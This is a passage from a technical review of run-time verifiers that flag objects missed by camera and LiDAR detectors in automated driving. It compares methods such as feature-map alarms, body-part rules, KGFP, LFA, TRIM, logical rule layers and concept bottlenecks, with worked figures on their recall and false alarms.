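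Miller and colleagues suggest using Faster R-CNN's proposals as a warning signal. Whenever the classifier mistook an object for background, the proposal stage had already marked that region as a possible object. This result follows from the definition of a background failure, which requires a fitting box, because every box in Faster R-CNN starts as a proposal. The detector also makes about 1,000 proposals per image, while COCO images contain an average of seven labelled objects. Most proposals that produce no detection are therefore correctly rejected, and a verifier needs a way to pick out the few that are wrongly rejected.

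The five mechanisms identified by Miller and colleagues don't include the backbone as a source of misses, because it neither locates nor classifies objects. But if a pedestrian in dark clothing produces almost no response in the feature maps, the later layers lack the information to detect the pedestrian. The miss then counts as a proposal or background failure, and no verifier that uses the same maps can recover the missing information.

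### Searching feature maps for missed traffic signs

In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) built an early example of this kind of alarm for missed traffic signs. They had noticed that when their detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still responded strongly at the sign's position.

They first ruled out the simpler remedy of lowering the detector's score threshold, because a threshold that suits one kind of weather fails in another. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in ordinary Belgian street images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. It would have had to accept every candidate box to bring the miss rate in rain or fog down to about 25%.

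The alarm works in four steps:

1. It takes one layer of the network and keeps the strongest response at each position.
2. It draws a box around each region where the response exceeds a cut-off, and ignores regions where the detector has already reported a sign.
3. For each remaining region, it collects the strongest response in each of 4,640 channels (the separate feature maps that different layers produce).
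4. A small classifier uses these 4,640 numbers to decide whether the region contains a missed sign or an "imposter", such as a bright shop front.

At 80% recall, the alarm had 90% precision on the Belgian images, raising about 9 false alarms for every 80 missed signs it found. In simulated fog, precision fell to 76.5%, or about 25 false alarms for every 80 missed signs found. A separate image classifier that re-examined the detector's rejected boxes reached only 49% precision at the same recall, even in clear weather. The alarm also reached 91% precision on German images, although Rahman and colleagues had trained it only on Belgian ones.

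The recall figure has a gap similar to the one in Ramanagopal and colleagues' results. It counts only regions with a strong response, so a missed sign that produced no response doesn't lower it. The researchers also trained the alarm on the same images as the detector. A detector usually makes fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on its training images, so the alarm may have learned from an unrepresentative set of misses. Traffic signs are also an easy case because they are conspicuous and nearly uniform by design, whereas pedestrians vary far more.

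### A body part but no person

A verifier can also apply a rule to the network's internal features. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, used the rule that heads and limbs belong to people. If the features indicate an arm where the detector has reported no person, the detector has probably missed someone. This check looks for parts everywhere, whereas the earlier check for wheels and arms looked only inside reported boxes and so could find only ghosts.

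An ordinary detector has no output for "arm", so the researchers attached a very small model to one of its layers for each of five body parts: eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. They trained each model on labelled examples to mark the pixels that show its body part, and left the detector unchanged.

The rule then has to cope with uncertain answers. Let *a* be the evidence for a body part at a pixel, between 0 and 1, and let *b* be the score of a reported person there, or 0 if the detector has reported nobody. In one of the versions tested, the strength of the alarm at that pixel is

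$$M = a\,(1-b)$$

If the features strongly indicate an arm, with *a* = 0.9, and the detector reports no person, the alarm strength is 0.9. If the detector reports a person there with a score of 0.95, the alarm strength falls to 0.045. The verifier averages these values over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a head in the test images, so that single noisy pixels don't trigger an alarm. The highest average becomes the score for the whole image.

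Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on COCO with two detectors, EfficientDet D1 and the larger Mask R-CNN. The AUROC, often used to compare such methods, is the chance that a verifier ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect verifier gives 1. The rule's AUROC for individual pixels was about 0.85 with EfficientDet and 0.83 with Mask R-CNN, but for whole images it was only about 0.70 and 0.63.

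The paper also reports that, with EfficientDet, the verifier could catch at least 98% of the faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. The published scores suggest that EfficientDet made a qualifying error in roughly 60% of the images, so a verifier that flagged every image would do about as well. The paper's other setting, with a precision of at least 95% and a recall of at least 10%, is more informative. A developer could trust those alarms, but they would cover only a small part of the misses.

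The verifier recovered fewer of Mask R-CNN's misses than of EfficientDet's. This may be because Mask R-CNN, the better detector, already makes good use of the information in its features, so those features contain little sign of the people it still misses. If this pattern holds more widely, internal signals will become less useful for predicting misses as detectors improve.

The small models are also inaccurate. The ankle model for EfficientDet had an IoU of at most 0.14 with the labelled ankles, and even the eye model reached only 0.34. But an engineer can see why the rule raised an alarm, which is a practical advantage over a trained classifier. The researchers inspected the worst violations and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A team could collect training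 images for these cases.

### Comparing the detector with a foundation model

The verifiers described so far rely on the detector's own features. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP; Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) adds a second network, DINO. DINO is a foundation model, a network that has learned general visual features from a very large collection of images, in this case without labels. It doesn't detect objects.

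KGFP takes the feature maps of the detector YOLOv8 and DINO's summary of the same image, and converts each into a list of 64 numbers. These lists can be treated as directions in a 64-dimensional space, *e*<sub>det</sub> and *e*<sub>DINO</sub>. The verifier measures the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{e_{\text{det}}\cdot e_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert e_{\text{det}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{DINO}}\rVert}$$

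During training, KGFP learns to make the angle small for images in which YOLOv8 found every person and large for images in which it missed at least one. After training, KGFP accepts an image if *s* is above 0.843 (an angle below about 33 degrees) and rejects it otherwise.

The researchers tested KGFP on 2,693 COCO images containing 10,777 people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all these people, and 84.5% of those in the images that KGFP accepted.

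Recall rose because the KGFP verifier set aside the images with the most misses, not because it found people whom YOLOv8 had missed. The result therefore depends on how many images KGFP rejected, which Zimmermann and colleagues don't report. They chose the threshold so that KGFP would reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, but it also rejects images with misses, as intended.

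The recall figures do give a minimum for the number of people in the rejected images. Let *N* be the number of people in all the images and *A* the number in the accepted ones. YOLOv8 can't have found more people in the accepted images than in all of them:

$$0.845\,A \leq 0.643\,N \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \leq 0.761\,N$$

At least 24% of the people, or about 2,600, were therefore in images that KGFP rejected. The real number is higher unless YOLOv8 missed everyone in those images. Someone sorting photographs can set rejected images aside for manual inspection, but a vehicle can't skip rejected frames because it has to keep driving.

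COCO also consists of everyday photographs, such as people at dinner tables or on ski slopes, rather than driving scenes. A verifier trained on them may not recognise the situations in which a detector misses a pedestrian at a crossing. The closest test to driving conditions used images with rain, snow and fog. With the threshold unchanged, recall was 71.4% in the accepted images and 66.1% in all images, a much smaller gain.

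KGFP is meant to fail safely. If an unfamiliar image makes either network produce meaningless features, KGFP should reject it, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. The tests on unusual images don't fully support this. In the cartoons that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 had found only 19.3% of the people.

KGFP's results on ordinary photographs are still much better than those of methods that only look for unfamiliar inputs. Three such methods, applied to YOLOv8's features, raised recall in the accepted images to between 65.1% and 65.5%, barely above the recall from accepting every image. This fits the earlier point that a detector often misses people in familiar scenes. A classifier that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so KGFP's advantage seems to come from combining them with the detector's features. The angle itself contributes little,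 since replacing it with an ordinary small network lowered recall by less than a percentage point.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that uses a foundation model to learn what the training images look like. It flags scenes that differ from them, without access to the perception network. Filtering out the flagged images improved the results of networks that label every pixel of a street scene. This verifier is easier to add to a vehicle whose detector comes from a supplier, but it has no information about how the detector processed a familiar scene.

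KGFP has to run two large networks on every frame, and the researchers haven't yet measured how long this takes. They suggest running the check only on some frames, which would reduce the computation but delay the alarm.

### Learning what a failed frame looks like

Most recent work on driving data uses a simpler method. A developer runs a trained detector on labelled frames, marks whether it made an error on each one, and trains a second network to predict these marks from the detector's activations, the numbers its layers produce. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues applied this method to camera detectors in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (2023). They set the weakest activations in the backbone's last layer to zero and trained the second network on the rest.

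Early versions of these monitors marked a frame as an error if the detector's average precision fell below a limit. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) point out that such an average can hide a missed car, even one directly ahead, so they marked a frame as an error whenever the detector missed at least one object.

The same paper moved the method from cameras to LiDAR, where the last layer is less informative. A point cloud is mostly empty space, and far less than 1% of the last layer's activations were nonzero. Earlier layers keep more spatial detail, and using them improved error detection but required more computing.

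Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, let the verifier decide which layers to use. Their method, Layer Feature Attention, averages each channel in four stages of a camera detector's backbone and learns how much weight each stage deserves. They compared it with a classifier that uses only the detector's confidence scores and with one that uses only the last layer. These are the AUROC values:

| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four stages (LFA) |
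|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

BDD100K is a larger driving dataset than KITTI and covers more kinds of weather and light. Reading the internal layers clearly helps on KITTI, but on BDD100K the gain over plain confidence scores is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the last layer alone does worse than the scores. Internal signals may therefore add less on real roads than the KITTI results suggest.

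A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer missed alarms at a particular threshold. With DETR on KITTI, LFA raised no alarm on 21% of the error frames, compared with 6% for the last-layer method.

Keser and Knoll attribute some of LFA's false alarms to missing labels. In their two examples, the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that nobody had labelled. The missing labels don't make these alarms correct, because the detector did not miss those objects.

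### Following the activity over several frames

A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van disappears gradually, and the detector's internal activity may change before it loses the pedestrian. The verifier TRIM (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors CenterPoint, the LiDAR detector that Autoware uses by default, for such changes.

Storing full feature maps for several frames would take a lot of memory, so TRIM keeps five statistics for each channel: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two backbone layers with 384 channels in total, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network processes the numbers from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that CenterPoint has missed an object in the latest frame.

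The failure label covers a corridor that reaches 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 metres to either side. A frame counts as an error if the corridor contains at least one labelled road user with no CenterPoint box of a matching class within 3 metres. The corridor is similar to a safety zone, but it doesn't grow with speed.

The label is also lenient. It accepts any box with a score above 0.1, whereas Autoware drops boxes below 0.35. If CenterPoint gives a cyclist a score of 0.2, the cyclist is labeled as found, but Autoware's planner would never receive the box. The label therefore excludes many background failures, which are probably the easiest misses to trace, and leaves TRIM with the harder ones.

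Yatbaz and colleagues used the 850 labelled scenes of nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, and never split a scene between sets:

| Set | Scenes | Frames | Error frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 560 | 22,507 | 3,040 |
| Validation | 140 | 5,623 | 924 |
| Test | 150 | 6,019 | 918 |

Keeping scenes whole prevents the verifier from doing well just by remembering near-identical frames.

The verifier reached an AUROC of 0.686 on the test set with a single frame and 0.704 with four. Given one failed frame and one sound frame chosen at random, TRIM would rank them correctly about 70 times in 100 with four frames, roughly two more than with a single frame. The gain was larger than the variation between training runs, but both the gain and the advantage over random guessing are small.

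A verifier that used CenterPoint's confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. It treated a frame as suspicious if its highest score was low. But a missed object has no score to lower the maximum, and frames with errors tend to contain more objects, which makes a very high score more likely. The confidence classifier in the LFA comparison did not have this problem because it had learned from labelled errors how scores relate to misses.

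TRIM could also predict the label half a second ahead about as well as for the current frame. A detector that misses an object now will often still miss it half a second later, so a verifier can predict many future errors by recognising present ones. The result therefore does not establish that the activity changes before a miss begins, which would be a valuable finding. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to test whether TRIM can predict when an error starts.

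The verifier takes 0.16 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the statistics. It raises many false alarms at high recall, so Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a supporting signal rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

### An alarm without a location

To brake for a missed object, a planner needs to know where it is. Most of these verifiers can't provide that:

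| Verifier | Area that one alarm covers |
|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One region of the image |
| Schwalbe and colleagues | The pixels around a body part |
| Yatbaz and colleagues (TRIM) | A corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide |
| Keser and Knoll | The whole image |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | The whole image |

If an alarm includes a location, the detector can examine that region again, or the vehicle can ignore the alarm when the person is far from its path. An alarm about the whole image allows only general responses, such as slowing down. Even the first two verifiers give only a position in the image, so the vehicle would need another sensor to measure the distance.

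Alarms for whole images also have a less obvious problem. The more objects an image contains, the more likely the detector is to miss one. Suppose YOLOv8 finds each person with a probability of 64.3%, as on COCO, and misses them independently. It then misses someone in 36% of the images with one person, but in

$$1 - 0.643^4 \approx 83\%$$

of the images with four. A verifier could therefore predict many failures just by recognising crowded scenes. TRIM's results point the same way, since its error frames contained more objects. Neither the KGFP nor the TRIM experiments include a verifier that only counts the reported objects, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of their performance comes from traces of the missed objects themselves. On the road, such a verifier would raise its alarms mostly in busy traffic, whether or not the missed object mattered.

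Limiting the alarm to a zone around the vehicle reduces both problems. *TRIM* does this with its corridor. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) earlier used an ellipse that reached 30 metres ahead, 20 metres behind and 10 metres to each side.

They tried two ways of focusing on the ellipse. In one, the verifier received the complete activations, but its training labels counted only misses inside the ellipse. In the other, they also removed all LiDAR points outside it and ran the remaining points through a copy of the detector's first layers. Removing the points raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.809 for CenterPoint on nuScenes, but lowered it from 0.835 to 0.738 for another detector, PointPillars, on KITTI. Cropping can cut an object at the edge of the zone in half, and it makes the vehicle run much of the detector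 twice. Changing only the labels costs nothing at run time, so it seems the better starting point. (These values can't be compared directly with TRIM's, because the two papers define a miss differently.)

A zone doesn't help if the sensor never recorded the object, because all these verifiers use the same camera image or point cloud as the detector. KGFP's foundation model was trained on different data, which may help with unfamiliar shapes, but it receives the same image.

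The trained verifiers, like the fine-tuned check for body and car parts, depend on one version of the detector, because retraining the detector can change what its channels respond to. After each update, a developer has to retrain the verifier on the new detector's misses, unless a single training run produces both the detector and the verifier.

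## Building the checks into the network

A built-in verifier is part of the detector's architecture or training. Keser planned one as the second stage of a doctoral project and named the concept bottleneck as a candidate design, but reported no experiment.

Researchers have built checks into networks by adding logical rules to the training or the final layer, making decisions pass through named concepts, adding an output for uncertainty, or changing how the network processes LiDAR data. They did not count missed objects in most of their experiments, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses.

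### Rules for labelling road users

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 logical rules to a set of 22 driving videos. Each box in the videos surrounds a road user or traffic light and has several of 41 labels, which describe what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels, such as "red" and "green" on the same traffic light. Others restrict who can do what; for example, anything labelled "crossing" must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

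The researchers then tested six networks trained on the videos without the rules. At every score threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule.

Many of these violations may come from missing labels rather than impossible combinations of labels. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two. One requires every box to contain a road user or traffic light, and the other requires everything except traffic lights to have a location. The share of rule-breaking predictions also reached 99% at the highest threshold, where the fewest labels survive. Still, all six networks labelled some traffic lights as red and green at once.

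### A penalty during training

One way to use the rules is to add a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

$$L_{\text{rules}} = \alpha \sum_i \big(1 - t(r_i)\big)$$

Here *t*(*r<sub>i</sub>*) measures how well the network's scores satisfy rule *i*, from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the penalty. One version treats the scores as independent probabilities. For the rule about crossing, the penalty before weighting is then

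$$1 - t = s_{\text{crossing}}\,(1 - s_{\text{pedestrian}})\,(1 - s_{\text{cyclist}})$$

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road, and the network gives "crossing" a score of 0.6, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "cyclist" 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies the object as crossing but as neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist. The penalty is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.34.

Training can reduce this penalty by raising the score for "pedestrian" or "cyclist", or by lowering the score for "crossing". With these numbers, lowering "crossing" works fastest, so the penalty on its own would train the network to stop reporting that anyone is crossing. Correct labels in the training data counteract this, so the penalty needs good labels to work as intended.

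On the ROAD-R videos, the penalty raised the best network's average precision, averaged over the labels, from 30.78% to 31.78%. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three weights for each of three ways of calculating *t* and reported the best weight for each way, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several results. The penalty did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule.

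Rule penalties can also need a lot of memory. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a method that stores the rules more compactly, cutting memory use from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB, which modern graphics processors can handle. The survey also covers MOD-CL, a detector trained with such a penalty to give each box several compatible labels.

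### A final layer that corrects the scores

A network trained with a penalty can still break a rule. To guarantee that it doesn't, a developer can add a final layer that corrects the scores. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, designed a layer for rules such as "if something is crossing and is not a pedestrian, it is a cyclist". The layer raises the last score in the rule as far as necessary:

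$$s'_{\text{cyclist}} = \max\big(s_{\text{cyclist}},\ \min(s_{\text{crossing}},\ 1 - s_{\text{pedestrian}})\big) = \max\big(0.3,\ \min(0.6,\ 0.8)\big) = 0.6$$

The first two scores are still 0.6 and 0.2, but the third has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. The network reports a crossing cyclist, which satisfies the rule, but the person is a pedestrian.

An engineer could also write the rule as "if something is crossing and is not a cyclist, it is a pedestrian". The layer would then raise the score for "pedestrian" to 0.6, which is right in this case but would be wrong for many cyclists. The method can't use both versions together, because each score would depend on the other being low.

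Other layers can change any of the labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues search for the correction with the lowest penalty, where changing a label carries a higher penalty if the network was sure of it and is usually right about it. The layer in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives every forbidden combination of labels a probability of zero, rescales the probabilities of the rest and picks the most probable combination.

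Suppose these are the only three labels, the network is equally reliable on each, and the crossing rule is the only rule. The methods then give different answers for the same pedestrian:

| Correction | Labels reported |
|---|---|
| None | Crossing |
| Layer that can add "cyclist" | Crossing, cyclist |
| Layer that can add "pedestrian" | Crossing, pedestrian |
| Cheapest change | None |
| Most probable permitted combination | None |

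Removing "crossing" has a penalty of 0.6, compared with 0.7 for adding "cyclist" and 0.8 for adding "pedestrian". The resulting empty answer is also the most probable one that the rule permits. All four corrections satisfy the rule, but only one is right, and two delete the only sign of the pedestrian. ROAD-R's rule that every box must contain a road user or traffic light would exclude the empty answer, and both methods would then report a crossing cyclist.

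Training must also account for the correction. In the example with the added cyclist, the wrong score of 0.6 comes from the score for "crossing", so an ordinary loss would push the "crossing" score down even though someone is crossing. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz work through a case with the same three numbers and change the loss so that the network learns to raise the two correct scores instead.

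Correction guarantees that the labels satisfy the rules, but the measured gains from correction alone are small. When Giunchiglia and colleagues changed as few labels as possible, the scores of all six networks fell. When they weighted the changes instead of only counting them, no score fell, but none rose by more than 0.2 points. The best network scored 31.78 with the penalty alone and 31.81 with both the penalty and the correction, so nearly all of its gain came from the penalty.

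*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides correction layers as a software package. A developer can add a layer to a trained network or include it during training. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised average precision from 0.288 to 0.303.

None of these experiments counted missed objects separately, and the rules apply only to boxes that the network has already proposed.

### Why an empty scene can satisfy the rules

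The rule "if a car is reported, it must have a location" is logically the same as "either no car is reported, or it has a location", so a network that misses the car satisfies the rule automatically.

The example file in *PiShield* has the same weakness. Its four rules require every traffic light to have a colour and forbid any two colours on the same light. If the network reports no traffic light and no colours, it satisfies all four, even with a red light in full view. In ROAD-R, a box with no labels satisfies 241 of the 243 rules. If the network doesn't propose a box, the other two don't apply.

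Bortolotti and colleagues provide a recent measurement of the gap between consistency and truth. With rules written by experts, their layer can't produce a forbidden combination on ROAD-R, yet its recall was only 0.30. The network found less than a third of the correct labels while never breaking a rule. (This figure concerns labels, so it can't be read as the share of objects found.)

A wrong rule can also cause errors. If it forbids a combination that occurs on real roads, the layer makes the right answer impossible, however clear the image is. Bortolotti and colleagues asked language models to write the rules from plain English descriptions. The models' rules usually matched the experts' across the 18 tasks tested, but on ROAD-R the best model's rules differed, and recall fell by a further 0.07.

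### Rules that can demand a missing object

A rule can expose a missed object only if it starts from other evidence and concludes that the object must be there. Schwalbe and colleagues used such a rule, that an arm belongs to a person. ROAD-R contains similar rules, such as "if something is pushing an object, it is a pedestrian". If the network detects the pushing but not the pedestrian, this rule can supply the missing label.

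ROAD-R's rule that every box must contain a road user or traffic light is stronger. It could recover an object that the network had placed in a box but mistaken for background, which was the most common kind of miss in the study by Miller and colleagues. But nearly all the boxes a detector examines are empty, so applying the rule to every box would fill the scene with false detections. A developer needs some other evidence that a box contains an object before enforcing the rule on it.

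*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the behaviour of other drivers as a sign of a missed obstacle. In a driving simulator, one network turns images from six cameras into a map of the surroundings, and another classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing. If at least two vehicles make the same lane change near the same place within 20 seconds, and no junction explains it, the system treats the lane as blocked and adds an obstacle if the network has reported none there. The rules run in a separate layer after the networks.

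This experiment did measure misses. In four recordings with a stopped vehicle in the road, the network alone found the obstacle in 23% to 93% of frames, and with the rule added, the system found it in every frame. However, every frame contained an obstacle, and the drivers always changed lane around it, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%. The test can't show how often the rule would make the system report an obstacle that isn't there when drivers change lane to overtake or to leave a motorway.

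The rule also depends on other traffic, so it can't help on an empty road. In each BlueCruise crash, only one car swerved ahead of the Ford, which would not have been enough to trigger the rule. Even if a second car had swerved, the Ford would have had only moments to react.

More general rules of this kind need a network that identifies how objects relate to each other. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) proposes training networks to produce scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and the relations between them. It describes computing fast enough and getting suitable datasets as challenges, and its own dataset work begins in a simulator.

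### An output for the network's uncertainty

Kimbrell and colleagues also tested a version that applies the rules only when the network is uncertain. For this they changed the network's final layer. Instead of a probability for each class, it outputs an amount of evidence α<sub>c</sub>, from which the system calculates both a probability and an uncertainty:

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_k \alpha_k} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{C}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

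*C* is the number of classes. The mapping network has four: vehicle, drivable road, lane marking and other. The value *u* is high when there is little evidence for any class, as there should be for something absent from the training data. Three cases show how it differs from an ordinary confidence score:

| Evidence for the four classes | Highest probability | Uncertainty *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 37, 1, 1, 1 | 0.925 | 0.1 |
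| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the second case the network has plenty of evidence, but it is evenly divided, as it might be for a blurred edge between two familiar things. In the third case it has hardly any evidence. The highest probability is the same in both cases, so only *u* distinguishes the ambiguous input from the unfamiliar one.

The researchers tested the uncertainty output with animals on the road, an object the network had never seen in training. The network alone missed the animals in every frame. With the uncertainty output, the system found them in 29% of the relevant frames in one simulated town and 33% in another, with no false alarms. Those percentages would fit two frames out of seven and two out of six, so the sample was probably very small. Kimbrell and colleagues say the remaining misses occurred because the uncertainty output didn't always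 trigger the rules.

In a related test, researchers tried to detect red traffic lights in images with added noise. They used the other kind of uncertainty, which is high when the best class has a low probability, and inferred the light's colour from the movement of nearby vehicles. The share of red lights found rose from 42–79% to 77–99%, depending on the town. But they based the threshold on the average uncertainty over the whole recording, which a vehicle can't know while driving.

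The mapping network calculates its uncertainty for each point on the map, at a resolution of 20 centimetres, so an alarm could in principle include a location, which most of the internal-signal verifiers don't provide. The animal test scored whole frames, so it didn't measure how accurate that location would be. The uncertainty estimate also can't help when the network is confidently wrong. If the network mistakes a half-hidden pedestrian for ordinary road, it may assign plenty of evidence to "drivable road".

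### Decisions that pass through named concepts

The separate concept-bottleneck verifier checked for wheels and arms inside reported boxes. When the bottleneck is part of the network, the network must recognise such concepts before it can make any decision.

Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built a traffic-sign classifier this way. One network detects 43 concepts, such as "triangular", "red border" and "construction-site symbol", and a second network classifies the sign from those concepts alone. Over 50 training runs, the average recall was 95.7%, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary network. The concept-based classifier therefore failed to recognise roughly three times as many signs, 4.3% compared with 1.4%.

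In return, an engineer can trace an error to a concept. The best version with a bottleneck misclassified one roadworks sign as a "yield" sign because it had not recognised the construction-site symbol. This error would be dangerous in the intended use, where a roadworks sign prompts the vehicle to hand control back to the driver.

The researchers also propose checking the concepts at run time. Each sign must have one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and no more than three digits and three symbols. The misread roadworks sign passes all of these checks because the network detected a white triangle with a red border and no symbol. Another sign broke two of the rules because the network failed to recognise the relevant concepts. The checks can catch a sign with no recognised shape or colour, but they miss an absent symbol because they do not require one.

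Every image in this test showed a sign, so the experiment measured only classification errors. Its results don't show whether a bottleneck would make a detector miss fewer signs along a road.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) comes closer to detection. A pretrained network proposes boxes, and the system looks for concepts in each box and in the image as a whole. If the network doesn't propose a box for an object, that object can affect only the whole-image concepts, which don't include a position. The system also discards boxes that are very small or uncertain and limits how many it keeps. On a road, this could remove distant pedestrians before the system checks their boxes for concepts.

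The experiments tested whether the system could classify photographs, so they did not measure how often it misses objects. Keser had already warned that bottlenecks depend on the presence and quality of recognisable features and can lose important details.

### Physical consistency in the sensor data

A developer can also redesign the network so that it learns from physical evidence in the sensor data. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) did this to defend against attackers who shine laser pulses at a LiDAR to create false points. A mostly hidden car reflects only a few pulses, so detectors learn to accept small clusters of points as cars. The detectors tested also accepted fake clusters with nothing in front of them to hide the rest of the car, and about 80% of the attacks succeeded.

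The researchers compared two defences. The first, a separate check for laser pulses passing through the space that a reported car should fill, cut the attacks' success rate to 5.5%. The second, a redesigned network, cut it to about 2.3%. This network first scores each point as seen from the sensor, where it is clearest which objects hide others, and then gives the detector those scores along with the points.

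Both figures count fake cars, so they measure protection against ghosts. The same physics might help with misses, because a network could learn that something must have caused a gap in the points, even if it didn't recognise the object. But a wet road can leave a similar gap by reflecting the pulses away from the sensor, so the network would have to learn to tell the two apart.

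## Choosing between a built-in and a separate verifier

Few experiments with built-in checks have counted missed objects, so the case for these checks still rests mainly on an argument Keser made in 2023. Keser correctly explained why one common kind of verifier can't find missed objects. The argument for building the check into the network is less convincing, because some verifiers outside the network can find them.

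### Keser's argument and later results

The argument has four steps:

1. A parallel verifier runs beside the network, and only the network's output activates it.
2. A missed object produces no output.
3. The verifier therefore never runs on a missed object, and can find only ghosts.
4. Moving the verifier into the network's architecture should therefore reduce misses as well as ghosts.

Keser presented this as a plan for a doctorate that had begun in May 2022. The first stage was a parallel verifier, such as the check for wheels and arms. The second stage would build an explainable check into the network. The third would use collaborative perception, which combines several views of the same scene.

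No results for the second stage seem to have followed. The entry for Mert Keser in a database of computer-science authors lists eight papers from 2021 to 2025, and none of their titles mentions a detector with a built-in verifier. This is only weak evidence, because titles leave out a lot.

LFA, the 2026 verifier by Keser and Knoll, does respond to missed objects, but it is separate from the detector. They froze the detector, then trained LFA on its misses. On the BDD100K driving dataset, LFA failed to flag 13% of the frames in which the detector DETR had missed an object. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, it failed to flag 3% of such frames.

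The 3% came with many false alarms. The AUROC equals the verifier's recall averaged over all possible false-alarm rates. If the chosen threshold gives a false-alarm rate of *f*, recall is at least 0.969 at every higher rate. The AUROC with Faster R-CNN was 0.716, so

$$(1-f)\times 0.969 \leq 0.716 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \geq 0.26$$

The verifier therefore raised an alarm on at least 26% of the frames without a miss. It still warned of many misses, although step 3 seems to rule out doing so from outside the detector.

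### Trigger, evidence and location

Step 3 doesn't apply to LFA, because LFA runs on every frame regardless of the detector's output. In the argument, "parallel" and "activated by the output" mean the same thing, but a developer can choose them separately. The developer must also choose what evidence the verifier uses.

| Verifier | What starts the check | Evidence | Location | Response to a missed object |
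|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for wheels and arms | A reported object | Camera image inside the box | Outside the network | None |
| Layer that enforces label rules | A proposed box | The network's label scores | Inside the network | Only if the network proposed a box |
| Check for unfamiliar scenes | Every frame | Camera image | Outside the network | Only if the scene is unusual |
| LFA | Every frame | The detector's internal activity | Outside, with access to the inside | An alarm without a location |
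| Geometric LiDAR detector | Every LiDAR sweep | LiDAR points | Outside the network | An alarm with a location, if the LiDAR recorded the object |

The first two verifiers, one outside the network and one inside, have almost the same blind spot because both check only what the network proposes. Moving a check inside the network helps only if the check also stops depending on those proposals.

If a verifier runs on every frame, the missed objects it can find depend on the data it uses. When the network misses a pedestrian, it may still have produced a bounding box that it later discarded, or a response in its feature maps. Any verifier that can read this evidence can use it, whether it is built into the network or separate. If there is no such evidence, only other data, such as LiDAR points, can reveal the miss.

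It follows from steps 1 to 3 that something other than the object list must trigger the check, but not that the check has to be inside the network.

Computation time is a better argument for Keser's conclusion. The check for wheels and arms can't search an image by itself, so a developer would have to run it everywhere an object might be. At one millisecond per box, checking RetinaNet's grid of 163,206 boxes one at a time would take nearly three minutes. The network has already computed features for all those boxes, so a check that reuses them could be much faster.

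### Reasons to build the check in

A built-in check has access to the candidates that the detector discards. On COCO, most missed objects had such a candidate. If the supplier allows it, a developer can change the detector's interface to give a separate verifier access to these candidates too. In their study of foundation models, Keser and colleagues call access to internal layers impractical in automated driving, so their check uses only the camera image. LFA, from two of the same researchers a year later, needs access to internal layers.

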